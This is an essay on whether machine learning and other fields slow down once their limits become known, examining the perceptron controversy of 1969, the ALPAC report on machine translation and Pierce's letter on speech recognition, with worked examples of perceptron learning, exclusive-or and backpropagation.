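# Does machine learning slow down once its limits are known?

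## The claim and how it can be tested

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns to do a task from examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. Most of what people now call AI, from image recognition to chatbots, is based on it. The field has gone through several periods of enthusiasm and disappointment since the 1950s, and its researchers have published a lot about what its methods cannot do. One reading of this history is that research fields generally lose momentum once people understand their obstacles, and that machine learning will too.

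The dominant technique is the neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) explains it with a program that spots hot dogs in photographs. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels goes in as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The numbers pass through several layers of simple computing units, called artificial neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, which sets how strongly one affects the next. Two neurons in the last layer stand for "hot dog" and "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless, and training adjusts the weights to improve them. The usual procedure, backpropagation, measures the error in the two final outputs, works back through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it, and changes every weight to reduce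 it. After millions of labelled pictures, the network gets fairly good. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection. This first stage of training is called pre-training. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at a task and make the better ones more likely. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), an essay by a machine-learning researcher, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model this way. DeepSeek gave an earlier model hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers.

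### Two forms of the claim, and a different claim

The strong form of the claim is that knowledge of a limit causes a slowdown, so the field would have kept its pace if nobody had described the obstacle. The weak form is only that slowdowns tend to follow such knowledge, whatever their cause. A known limit here means an obstacle that a field's own researchers have described in print, based on a proof, a measurement or repeated failure.

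Either form is easily confused with the claim that limits themselves slow a field, which may well be true but would hold whether or not anyone knew about the limits. The two claims predict different timing. If the limit itself causes the slowdown, results should flatten as the field gets near it, and the publication of a proof should change nothing. If knowledge of the limit causes the slowdown, people and money should leave after publication, even where results were still improving.

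Most sceptics of deep learning have argued about its limits rather than the effect of knowing them. MIT Technology Review published an article in 2017 on whether researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation, in which case progress might level off. Two years later, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* collected similar worries. Gary Marcus of New York University, who has often predicted where deep learning would fail, thought the field had "gotten ahead of its skis" and needed to change course. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington complained that deep learning was drawing students away from other ideas worth exploring, though he also expected it to drive another 20 years of advances by itself. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the data supported continuing success and that nobody could tell how far it would go.

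None of them claimed there that the field would slow down because it knew its limits. If anything, they wanted the limits better known, which is close to the opposite of the strong form. Marcus hoped that researchers would build background knowledge into their systems once they saw what was missing. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, complained to MIT Technology Review that most conference papers were minor variations, and wished people would ask what was deficient in current methods and work on that.

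### What counts as a limit, and what counts as slowing

The word "limit" can mean three different things. A limit of a method is something that one technique cannot do, though another might. Carlini gives the example of the vacuum tubes used in early computers. It is physically impossible to pack a million of them into a square inch, but this stopped mattering once the transistor was invented. A ceiling is a bound set by mathematics or physics that no method can pass. For example, a heat engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. For 800 and 300 kelvin, the ceiling is 62.5 per cent, whether the engine uses pistons or turbines. An open problem is a task that nobody has solved or shown to be impossible, such as building a commercially viable fusion power station.

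Only a ceiling can stop a field for good, and people can mistake a limit of a method for one, particularly when there is a proof attached. Carlini points out that physical laws explain why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the moon. A rocket gets there all the same. For language models he knows of no such law, only lines that critics draw, and then redraw when a model crosses them. (He does still expect something fundamental to get in the way, and admits that he has no idea what it will be.)

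"Slowdown" is just as slippery. Activity is the people, money and papers in a field. Performance is its results on a fixed yardstick, such as an error rate or the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Research productivity is the gain in performance per unit of effort or money. Suppose that an imaginary field builds machines to read handwritten postcodes, tests them on the same 1,000 envelopes every year, and starts from a score of 500:

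| Year | Researchers | Envelopes read correctly | Gain over the year | Gain per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 550 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 400 | 650 | 50 | 12.5 |

Performance rises steadily while activity doubles and productivity halves each year. If the funders stop hiring at 400 people and productivity halves once more, the gain drops to 25 envelopes in year 4. Anyone who watched only the scores would think the trouble began in year 4 and look for a cause around then, perhaps a critical paper, even though productivity had been falling since year 2.

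The apparent rate of progress also depends on how it is measured, although productivity falls by either measure. The field removed 10 per cent of its errors in year 1 (from 500 to 450) and 12.5 per cent in year 3 (from 400 to 350), so the same scores look like a mild acceleration when measured by the share of errors removed.

### How knowledge could slow a field

The most direct route is that people leave. A funder who reads that a method cannot do the job has a reason to spend the money elsewhere, and a doctoral student has a reason to pick another subject. Established researchers may be slower to go. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that scientists who run into difficulties tend to blame their own skill and not the assumptions they share, and that acceptance of those assumptions starts to break down when the difficulties persist. (This is how Laudan and colleagues set out his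 view, in a list of his separate claims.)

Progress also slows as easy problems run out and each further gain takes more work, and as a field nears its limit and has less left to gain. Both would happen even if nobody knew the limit. Knowing it slows progress further only by changing what people expect. For example, a company with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power, can estimate what the next improvement will cost and decide not to pay for it.

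### How knowledge could speed one up

Historians of technology have described the opposite effect. Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, used the term "reverse salient" for a part of an advancing system that lags and holds back the rest, like a dent in an army's front line. One of his examples, in Hughes (1991), *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, is the ship's magnetic compass. From the mid-nineteenth century, iron hulls replaced wooden ones and ships began to carry electric motors, and both changes disturbed the needle. The fault mattered more as guns improved, because a flawed reading produced a larger miss at longer range. Inventors who learned of the fault concentrated on it, and an arms race funded their work. By the eve of the First World War several of them, including the American Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the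 earth's rotation and is unaffected by stray magnetism.

Hughes drew a general lesson from this that is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. He thought opportunities for invention disappear once a system is in equilibrium, because inventors then have no known fault to work on. But the compass was a favorable case, since somebody had located the fault, navies would pay for a fix, and the rest of the ship kept improving. An obstacle that nobody can locate, in a system that few people want, might not get the same attention.

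Overcoming a limit can also mean replacing the system that has it. Thomas Edison's direct-current networks could not carry electricity cheaply beyond a certain distance. He tried using three wires instead of two, different arrangements of generators, and storage batteries. None fully solved the problem, but a rival system, alternating current, did.

The compass was already working badly when inventors turned to it. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant studied technologies that still work well, but that science gives reason to think will fail under future conditions or do much worse than a radically different design. He called this situation a presumptive anomaly. His main example is the aircraft engine. Piston engines and propellers were still improving in the 1930s, but aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could get close to the speed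 of sound, where propellers would work badly. According to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*, only "a handful of inventors" expected the piston engine to fall short at such speeds. Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930, according to HistoryNet, and a German aircraft with a turbojet by Hans von Ohain flew in August 1939.

Constant's case is unusually useful because it separates the effect of a limit from the effect of knowing about it. The limit had not yet slowed anyone down, but these inventors had good reason to expect that it would, and that expectation led them towards a better engine.

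The same engine's history also includes an example of the opposite effect. In 1923 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aviation research body, published *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* by Buckingham, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards. He calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller for the same thrust, and saw no prospect that it would ever be of practical value, even at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then in view. Hansen (1986) describes the consequences in *Engineer in Charge*, a history of the NACA's Langley laboratory, in the chapter *Exploring Unknown Technology*. Langley's researchers adopted Buckingham's conclusion and did little about jets through the 1920s and early 1930s. When a naval officer proposed a gas-turbine engine, two of the laboratory's engine specialists advised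 against it, and its chief agreed with them. It was 1939 before Eastman Jacobs, an aerodynamicist there, had a colleague rework the problem for speeds around 500 miles per hour, and this time jet propulsion looked worth an experiment. Buckingham had reasoned correctly from faulty assumptions, including that an aircraft turbine would have to be as huge and heavy as the industrial turbines of his day.

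A published limit seems to have slowed one laboratory, whose engineers treated the limit of one kind of machine as close to a general limit, but the cause is open to dispute. In *Missed Opportunities*, Negrel (1989) attributes the failure to the NACA's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. Secrecy also mattered, because Langley heard nothing concrete about the British turbojets until the summer of 1943, or about the German one until 1944.

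The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by how it responds to results that do not fit. In his account, members of a programme keep a hard core of assumptions and adjust a protective belt of further hypotheses around it. The programme is progressive as long as the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts already found by chance or by a rival programme. Lakatos thought that every theory faces anomalies from the start, so a list of known failures is weak evidence of decline. Stronger evidence would be that the adjustments have stopped predicting new facts.

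He gave no deadline for this, and his critic Paul Feyerabend asked why one should not always wait a bit longer. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a third state that deals with part of the difficulty. A programme is stagnant if its theorists carry on but outside circumstances prevent the experiments that would settle whether they are right. Branahl applies the term to present-day fundamental physics and does not mean it as a criticism of the ideas. The category does not cover a field with many results and no good theory of them, which is roughly the state of machine learning. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that deep learning was like building bridges before anyone had physics, when people put one up and saw whether it stood. Machine learning has plenty of experiments of that kind, so if it came to a halt, it would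 not be stagnant in Branahl's neutral sense.

### Traps in the evidence

Reverse causation is probably the worst of these problems. Funders seldom commission critical reviews of work they are happy with, and researchers have more reason to write about a method's faults once it has stopped producing good results. The decline then seems to follow the report of the limit, as the strong form of the claim predicts, when in fact it began earlier and prompted the report. This mistake is easy to make about the AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it supposedly collapsed. The only real way to guard against it is to check how activity and productivity were changing in the years before the limit was published.

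A field can also slow down for reasons other than a newly discovered limit. Carlini recalls the American space programme, which slowed although nobody had published a proof that rockets could go no further. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1 per cent in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five more and never recovered. Twelve people walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had been back when Carlini wrote in 2025. He blames the slowdown on a reliance on brute force and the lack of any direct financial return.

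Cases picked from memory will include too many collapses, because a collapse makes a good story, while a field that spent years getting past an obstacle is seldom mentioned outside its own journals. People also forget failed forecasts of a plateau. Carlini noted in March 2025 that only six months earlier people had been saying language models would not get beyond GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Newer models then improved through reinforcement learning, and the sceptics switched to a different argument. This bias in memory is a reason to compare the famous episodes with statistics on many fields.

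The result also depends on how the field is defined. Development of high-performance piston engines for aircraft dwindled after the Second World War, while aircraft flew faster than ever. A count of engineers working on piston engines would show a collapse after a known limit, but would not reflect the gains in speed. A fair test has to measure progress on the problem, such as flying fast or reading postcodes, even when the people who solve it work in a field with another name.

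## Perceptrons and the proof of 1969

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what a simple kind of neural network cannot compute. Within a few years hardly anyone in American AI worked on neural networks, and they did not come back into fashion until about 1986. Most of the leading researchers had already left the field when the book came out, so although the book is usually blamed for the decline, this is not a very clear case of a published limit causing a slowdown.

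### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, came up with the perceptron. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews, describes the demonstration he gave in July 1958 with his funder, the Office of Naval Research (ONR). A simulated perceptron classified 100 squares as left or right and got 97 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

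The Mark 1, which Rosenblatt's team later built, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors. Fixed connections led from the retina to 512 association units, each receiving signals from at most 40 sensors. Adjustable connections led from the association units to eight output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by a weight, added the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Only one layer of connections could learn, so people now call this a single-layer perceptron.

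Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the unit is off when it should be on, the weights on its active inputs go up by a fixed step and the threshold goes down by the same step. If it is on when it should be off, these changes are reversed. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can learn "and", which means switching on only when both inputs are 1. If the weights and threshold start at zero, the step is 1, and the cases repeat in the order (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0), the unit makes 12 mistakes before settling on weights of 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2, which give the right answer in all four cases.

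Rosenblatt claimed that the rule always succeeds after a finite number of corrections if suitable weights exist. Minsky, who had been at school with him, did not believe this at first. The claim turned out to be correct, and Minsky began to worry about what such a machine could not do.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. For a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, each of the four cases imposes a condition:

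| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first requires that θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Since no weights satisfy all four conditions, no learning rule can find weights that do.

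A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs.

A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only for (1,1). The output unit also has a weight of 1 on each input, plus a weight of −2 on the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5. Its total is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for (1,1), so it switches on only when exactly one input is 1.

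The result therefore shows a limit of a method, which a small change to the method avoids. The difficulty was learning the weights, because a training example gives the right answer for the output unit but not for the hidden one. After a mistake, it is unclear which weights caused it.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons in which each association unit is connected to only a few points on a large retina. They defined a perceptron's "order" as the largest number of points connected to any one unit. The perceptron's attraction was supposed to be that it combines small pieces of local evidence, but it no longer does so if the order a task needs keeps growing with the retina.

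Parity, whether the number of points that are on is odd or even, is the worst case. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes it on a retina of n points. Shuffling the points does not change parity, so adding up the perceptron's totals over every possible shuffle still gives the right answer. The sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. Parity changes each time m goes up by one, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n. At least one association unit must therefore take input from the entire retina.

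Minsky and Papert also showed that the order needed to compute connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, grows without limit as the retina gets larger. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to look at many hundreds of points each.

They had a simpler argument for units that each take input from only a small circle. Their example was a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a change at the right end, but both changes together would leave two pieces again. No unit takes input from both ends, so if either change alone lifts the total over the threshold, the two together lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the ends of the figure in place of the inputs.

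An ordinary computer program can easily test whether a figure is connected. It marks one black point, then that point's black neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and finally checks whether any black points remain unmarked.

All these theorems concern a single layer of adjustable weights. For networks with several layers, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called testing this judgement an important research problem and said that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem.

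### What researchers already knew

Much of this was already known by 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate how little a single layer could do. He added that several layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones. In an article in the same volume of the journal, Minsky predicted that perceptrons could probably never recognise the class of figures with two separate parts.

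Rosenblatt himself listed fifteen problems with perceptrons in his 1962 book, including the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier connections in a network. He was most pessimistic about abstract relations and about separating a figure from its background, a problem closely related to connectedness.

Minsky and Rosenblatt argued about this at conferences, and people remembered their quarrels as a spectator sport. Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky began their book soon afterwards but held it back for years while they turned their intuitions into proofs. Early researchers told Olazaran that many of the book's criticisms had already had an important effect by the mid-1960s, before it was published.

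### How three groups left

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had its own learning rule for single units, least mean squares (LMS), and tried to extend it to multilayer networks. In 1962 Widrow reported successful experiments on a tiny network with two adjustable layers, but the group never found a general method. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965, LMS was working very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, so the group switched to those. Engineers later used LMS in modems and to remove echo from long-distance telephone calls.

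At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group had built a neural-network machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of such a machine. Money was also running out, and Rosen remembered that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group turned to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them its main programming language. They then spent at least a year and a half persuading the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund a mobile robot, Shakey.

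Only Rosenblatt stayed, and he was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron he hoped would see, hear and speak, in the years before he died in a boating accident in 1971. Two men gave conflicting accounts of his funding, but neither blamed Minsky and Papert. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, recalled that his agency could offer $40,000 or $50,000 while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. A Cornell colleague remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until around 1970, when the Mansfield Amendment restricted Pentagon money to research of direct military relevance.

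### The "official" reading

Olazaran belongs to a school of sociologists who hold that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, and that one side wins by gathering more support. He thinks the theorems about one-layer networks gave no compelling reason to reject neural networks in general. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he attributes the "official" view that they did to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. Symbolic AI had most of the money, since ARPA favoured it and provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974.

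Minsky and Papert had funding in mind. Minsky told Olazaran that people had been seeking money for bigger machines that "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and Papert later admitted to some hostility. But Papert also objected to AI researchers' use of *Perceptrons* as proof that neural nets were universally bad. His 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) compares his part in the standard history to a fairytale role.

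David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. He also complained, fairly, that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as the finished design, but he could not say how to take the next one.

The opposing view is that the mathematics and the hardware gave researchers enough reason to leave. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Bottou (2015), in *Perceptrons Revisited*, stresses that the perceptron was a machine, not an algorithm, which helps explain why its supporters wanted money for bigger hardware. Papert, however, thought the experiments that revived the field in 1986 were so small that anybody could have run them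 "without much funding even in the 1960s".

The lack of a learning rule explains the slowdown better than slow computers do. Rosenblatt's, Widrow's and Rosen's groups all looked for one, and none found it. Widrow gave this as his reason for switching, and he dismissed the theorems as "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had been studying. Olazaran makes a stronger case about the 1970s, when a solution existed and few people wanted it.

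### Backpropagation

The solution was backpropagation. It cannot trace an error back through a sharp threshold, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally flips it. Researchers usually replace the sharp step with a smooth curve such as y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the unit's total minus its threshold. The slope of this curve is y(1 − y), so calculus gives the effect of a small change in any weight, however many units lie between that weight and the output.

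For example, suppose the exclusive-or network above, now with smooth units, receives the inputs (1,1). The hidden unit gives about 0.62, and the output unit gives about 0.56 when it should give 0. If the error is half the squared difference, the error rises with the output unit's total at a rate of 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.14. The hidden unit acts on the output through a weight of −2, and the hidden unit's slope is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The error therefore changes with the hidden unit's total at a rate of 0.14 × (−2) × 0.24, or about −0.07. Because this rate is negative, more activity in the hidden unit would reduce the error, so the rule raises the weights leading into it.

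Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed a version of this in the early 1970s, and control engineers had used similar calculations before him. He told Olazaran he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, as a way to get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. His thesis committee was doubtful too, and in 1974 he presented the method as a tool for forecasting. Werbos has an obvious stake in this account, but Minsky brought up the episode when Olazaran asked him about something else. Minsky said he had thought the method impractical because it learned slowly and tended to get stuck at weights that no small change would improve.

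Minsky's objection had some merit, since backpropagation has no guarantee of success like the one for single-layer perceptrons, but the method often worked anyway. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986, a year after Hinton and two colleagues described another way to train hidden units, the Boltzmann machine. Researchers soon used backpropagation to forecast signals, steer a car and play backgammon, although networks with many layers remained hard to train.

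### What slowed, and when

The early figures on research activity are mostly guesses by people involved. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. Minsky later spoke of "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s, and of several thousand papers up to 1969, followed by ten years without a significant one. For the 1970s, Olazaran names twelve researchers in neural networks and related subjects, only five in the United States, and says the list is incomplete. Some of the twelve had moved towards neuroscience and psychology, so counting only AI research would exaggerate the fall in activity.

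Better numbers exist for the revival. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT built a database of 2,740 papers from 1969 to 1988 and estimated that the community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A 1985 meeting in Santa Barbara had 60 participants, and a 1987 meeting in San Diego had 1,500. ARPA, by then called DARPA, approved a 28-month, $33 million programme. The growth began a little before the backpropagation paper, so that paper cannot be the only cause.

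No comparable record of performance exists, because the early groups did not share a benchmark. Minsky and Papert thought that the machines did well on very simple problems but that their performance fell rapidly as the problems got harder. If Rosen and Widrow remembered correctly, they were getting less for their effort by about 1965 and left after that, so research productivity seems to have fallen before activity did.

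This order of events counts against the strong form of the claim, that knowing a limit causes the slowdown. Researchers knew by 1961 that a single layer could not compute exclusive-or, and the main groups responded by working on several layers, much as Hughes's inventors concentrated on the faulty compass. They gave up three or four years before the book appeared because they could not solve that problem, which was still open and would have been just as hard if nobody had written about it.

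The book may still have prolonged the decline. Olazaran uses Hughes's idea of the reverse salient to argue that Minsky and Papert eventually helped the field by making clear which problem a revival would have to solve. But Hawkins and Rosenblatt had pointed to the same problem years earlier. Werbos's experience suggests a more harmful effect. He had a usable method but found that much of the scientific community did not consider neural networks an acceptable use for it. If the book did delay progress, it was mainly because readers treated its conjecture about networks with several layers as proved.

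## Machine translation and speech recognition after the critical reviews of the 1960s

Machine translation and speech recognition show better than the perceptron whether knowing a limit slows a field, because their best-known critic also influenced funding. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired a committee on machine translation, and most American funding for the subject ended after the committee's 1966 report. In 1969 he published a letter attacking speech recognition, and his own laboratory stopped working on it for several years. Both fields recovered using methods whose weaknesses were already well known.

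### The box in the pen

The main argument against automatic translation was older than Pierce's committee. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University surveyed the field for the Office of Naval Research. In his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) he called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim, and he developed the argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

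In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, because no dictionary or translation program gave it the relative sizes of things.

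Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, thought that enough surrounding words would determine a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will correctly interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" but misread "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

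His colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this absurd, because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", and storing facts would not be enough. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

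Bar-Hillel admitted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as some turned up, a person would have to check the output. He also warned against reading too much into partial success. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settled sixteen words and left three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions would remain. The job would look nearly finished, but he expected the rest to take many times as much effort as the work already done.

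This was a limit of the methods of his time, but Bar-Hillel presented it as close to permanent. He showed what the programs lacked, then more or less declared that nobody could supply it. His practical advice was milder. He wanted systems in which people and machines shared the work, and in 1959 he had encouraged basic research, including on "machines that will learn to translate".

The argument spread quickly. Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who later sat on Pierce's committee, broadly agreed with it and thought it too well known to repeat.

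### The committee's evidence

The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964, to advise the three government bodies that had paid for machine translation for about a decade. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is mostly about the market for translation. The committee compared the Air Force's machine system, whose output people had to correct by "postediting", with human translators:

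| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with postediting | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Not stated |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The prices are not strictly comparable. The last is for English words and the others are for Russian words, and the machine's $36 excludes overheads and equipment costs.

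Postediting accounted for 31 per cent of the cost of machine translation, and assembling the final pages another 40 per cent. A program whose output needed no correction would therefore have cut the cost only to about $25, and the Joint Publications Research Service would probably still have been cheaper. The committee also found no shortage of translators. The Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

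The translations were poor. In one test, people read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts 21 per cent more slowly than human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Postediting reduced these gaps to 11 and 13 per cent. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Two gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because Russian has one word for both. Checking the neighbouring words, as Weaver had proposed, would have resolved that ambiguity, so these systems fell well short of the limit Bar-Hillel had described.

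The committee added that sentences from a demonstration in 1954 were more readable than the new samples. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, John Hutchins (1996) objects to this comparison. The 1954 system was designed for a small set of sentences, while the later programs had to translate an ordinary article, and two of them were still experimental.

ALPAC did not recommend giving up on computers and language. It wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and to spend money on practical aids for translators. In a West German experiment, translators with ordinary reference books had needed on average 66 per cent more time than translators with a computer-made glossary for the text. Pierce later suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics alone. By ALPAC's count, the government had spent about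 $20 million in ten years on machine translation and related subjects, or $2 million a year, so he was asking for more money than before, for a different purpose. (Hutchins thinks that the amount spent on American translation research was nearer $12 million or $13 million.)

### What happened to translation research

Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made it almost shameful to be interested in the subject. Nelson (1967) could name only a few American institutions that still had projects, and Titus (1967) thought the bad publicity had made the field's future uncertain.

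Machine translation research in the United States began to decline before the ALPAC report of 1966. According to Hutchins, the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Other projects continued after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. The Texas project restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The Air Force used its translation system until 1970, then replaced it with Systran.

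Work also continued in Europe and Japan, where researchers had access to the same criticisms. The same knowledge went with different outcomes, which counts against the strong form of the claim. Hutchins blames ALPAC for considering only the American government's need for translations from Russian and ignoring commerce and other languages. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who helped to revive statistical methods, considers this a minor complaint, and in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2007) he asks who else would have wanted a technology that was bad and overpriced. I think Hutchins is right only about places where human translators were scarcer or demand was larger. ALPAC itself acknowledged that a pressing need might have changed its attitude.

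### Pierce's letter

In the summary of his 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?", Pierce wrote that the field had glamour and funds but that the results "have been less glamorous" (reproduced in IEEE, 2021).

Pierce's technical argument resembled Bar-Hillel's. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese article with the same title as Pierce's, recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Listeners hear only part of what people say and guess the rest. Pierce concluded that a machine could not transcribe general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He accepted that recognisers got 95 per cent of words right with small vocabularies and few speakers, but saw little economic use for them.

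According to Furui, this judgement stopped the research at Bell Labs until Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it several years later. By 1988, when *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* was published, the laboratory had systems with vocabularies of up to several hundred words for jobs such as taking orders and entering credit card numbers.

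Bell Labs is the clearest case so far of a belief about limits stopping research. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing such a belief, since Pierce was an executive there and could act on his opinion without publishing a letter. Church thinks the letter also discouraged funding elsewhere. The Pentagon's ARPA still paid for a speech-understanding programme between 1971 and 1975, though it was unhappy with the results.

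### The return of statistics

The statistical methods that revived both fields let machines crudely imitate how listeners guess words from context. Suppose a recogniser has to choose the last word of "The box was in the pen", and the sound scores 0.6 for "pain" and 0.4 for "pen". In a large collection of text, however, "pen" follows "in the" 20 times in 10,000 and "pain" only once. The recogniser multiplies each word's sound score by its frequency, getting 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008 for "pen" and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for "pain", so it chooses "pen".

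A statistical speech recognizer looks for the words W that maximize P(W) × P(sound | W), the probability of the words multiplied by the probability of the sound given those words. Statistical translation from Russian uses the same formula with the Russian sentence in place of the sound. Both kinds of program estimate the probabilities from examples, including existing translations, so nobody has to write out the rules.

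Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) included a section against the "overestimation of statistics". Statistical programs usually counted n-grams, or runs of n words. The linguist Noam Chomsky had made a more exact objection in the 1950s, that such counts miss any connection between words too far apart to fall in the same run. In "The man who said that the boxes were in the pen is arriving today", "is" must agree with "man", ten words earlier.

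Church agrees that Chomsky was right, but says that attempts to handle these connections between distant words tended to break more sentences than they fixed. Engineers did better by concentrating on the common, short-range connections. He also credits the growth of text collections. A collection of a million words had recently seemed large, but by the early 1990s many places had hundreds of millions. The field therefore advanced for years with a method whose limit was published in the 1950s.

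### Shared tests

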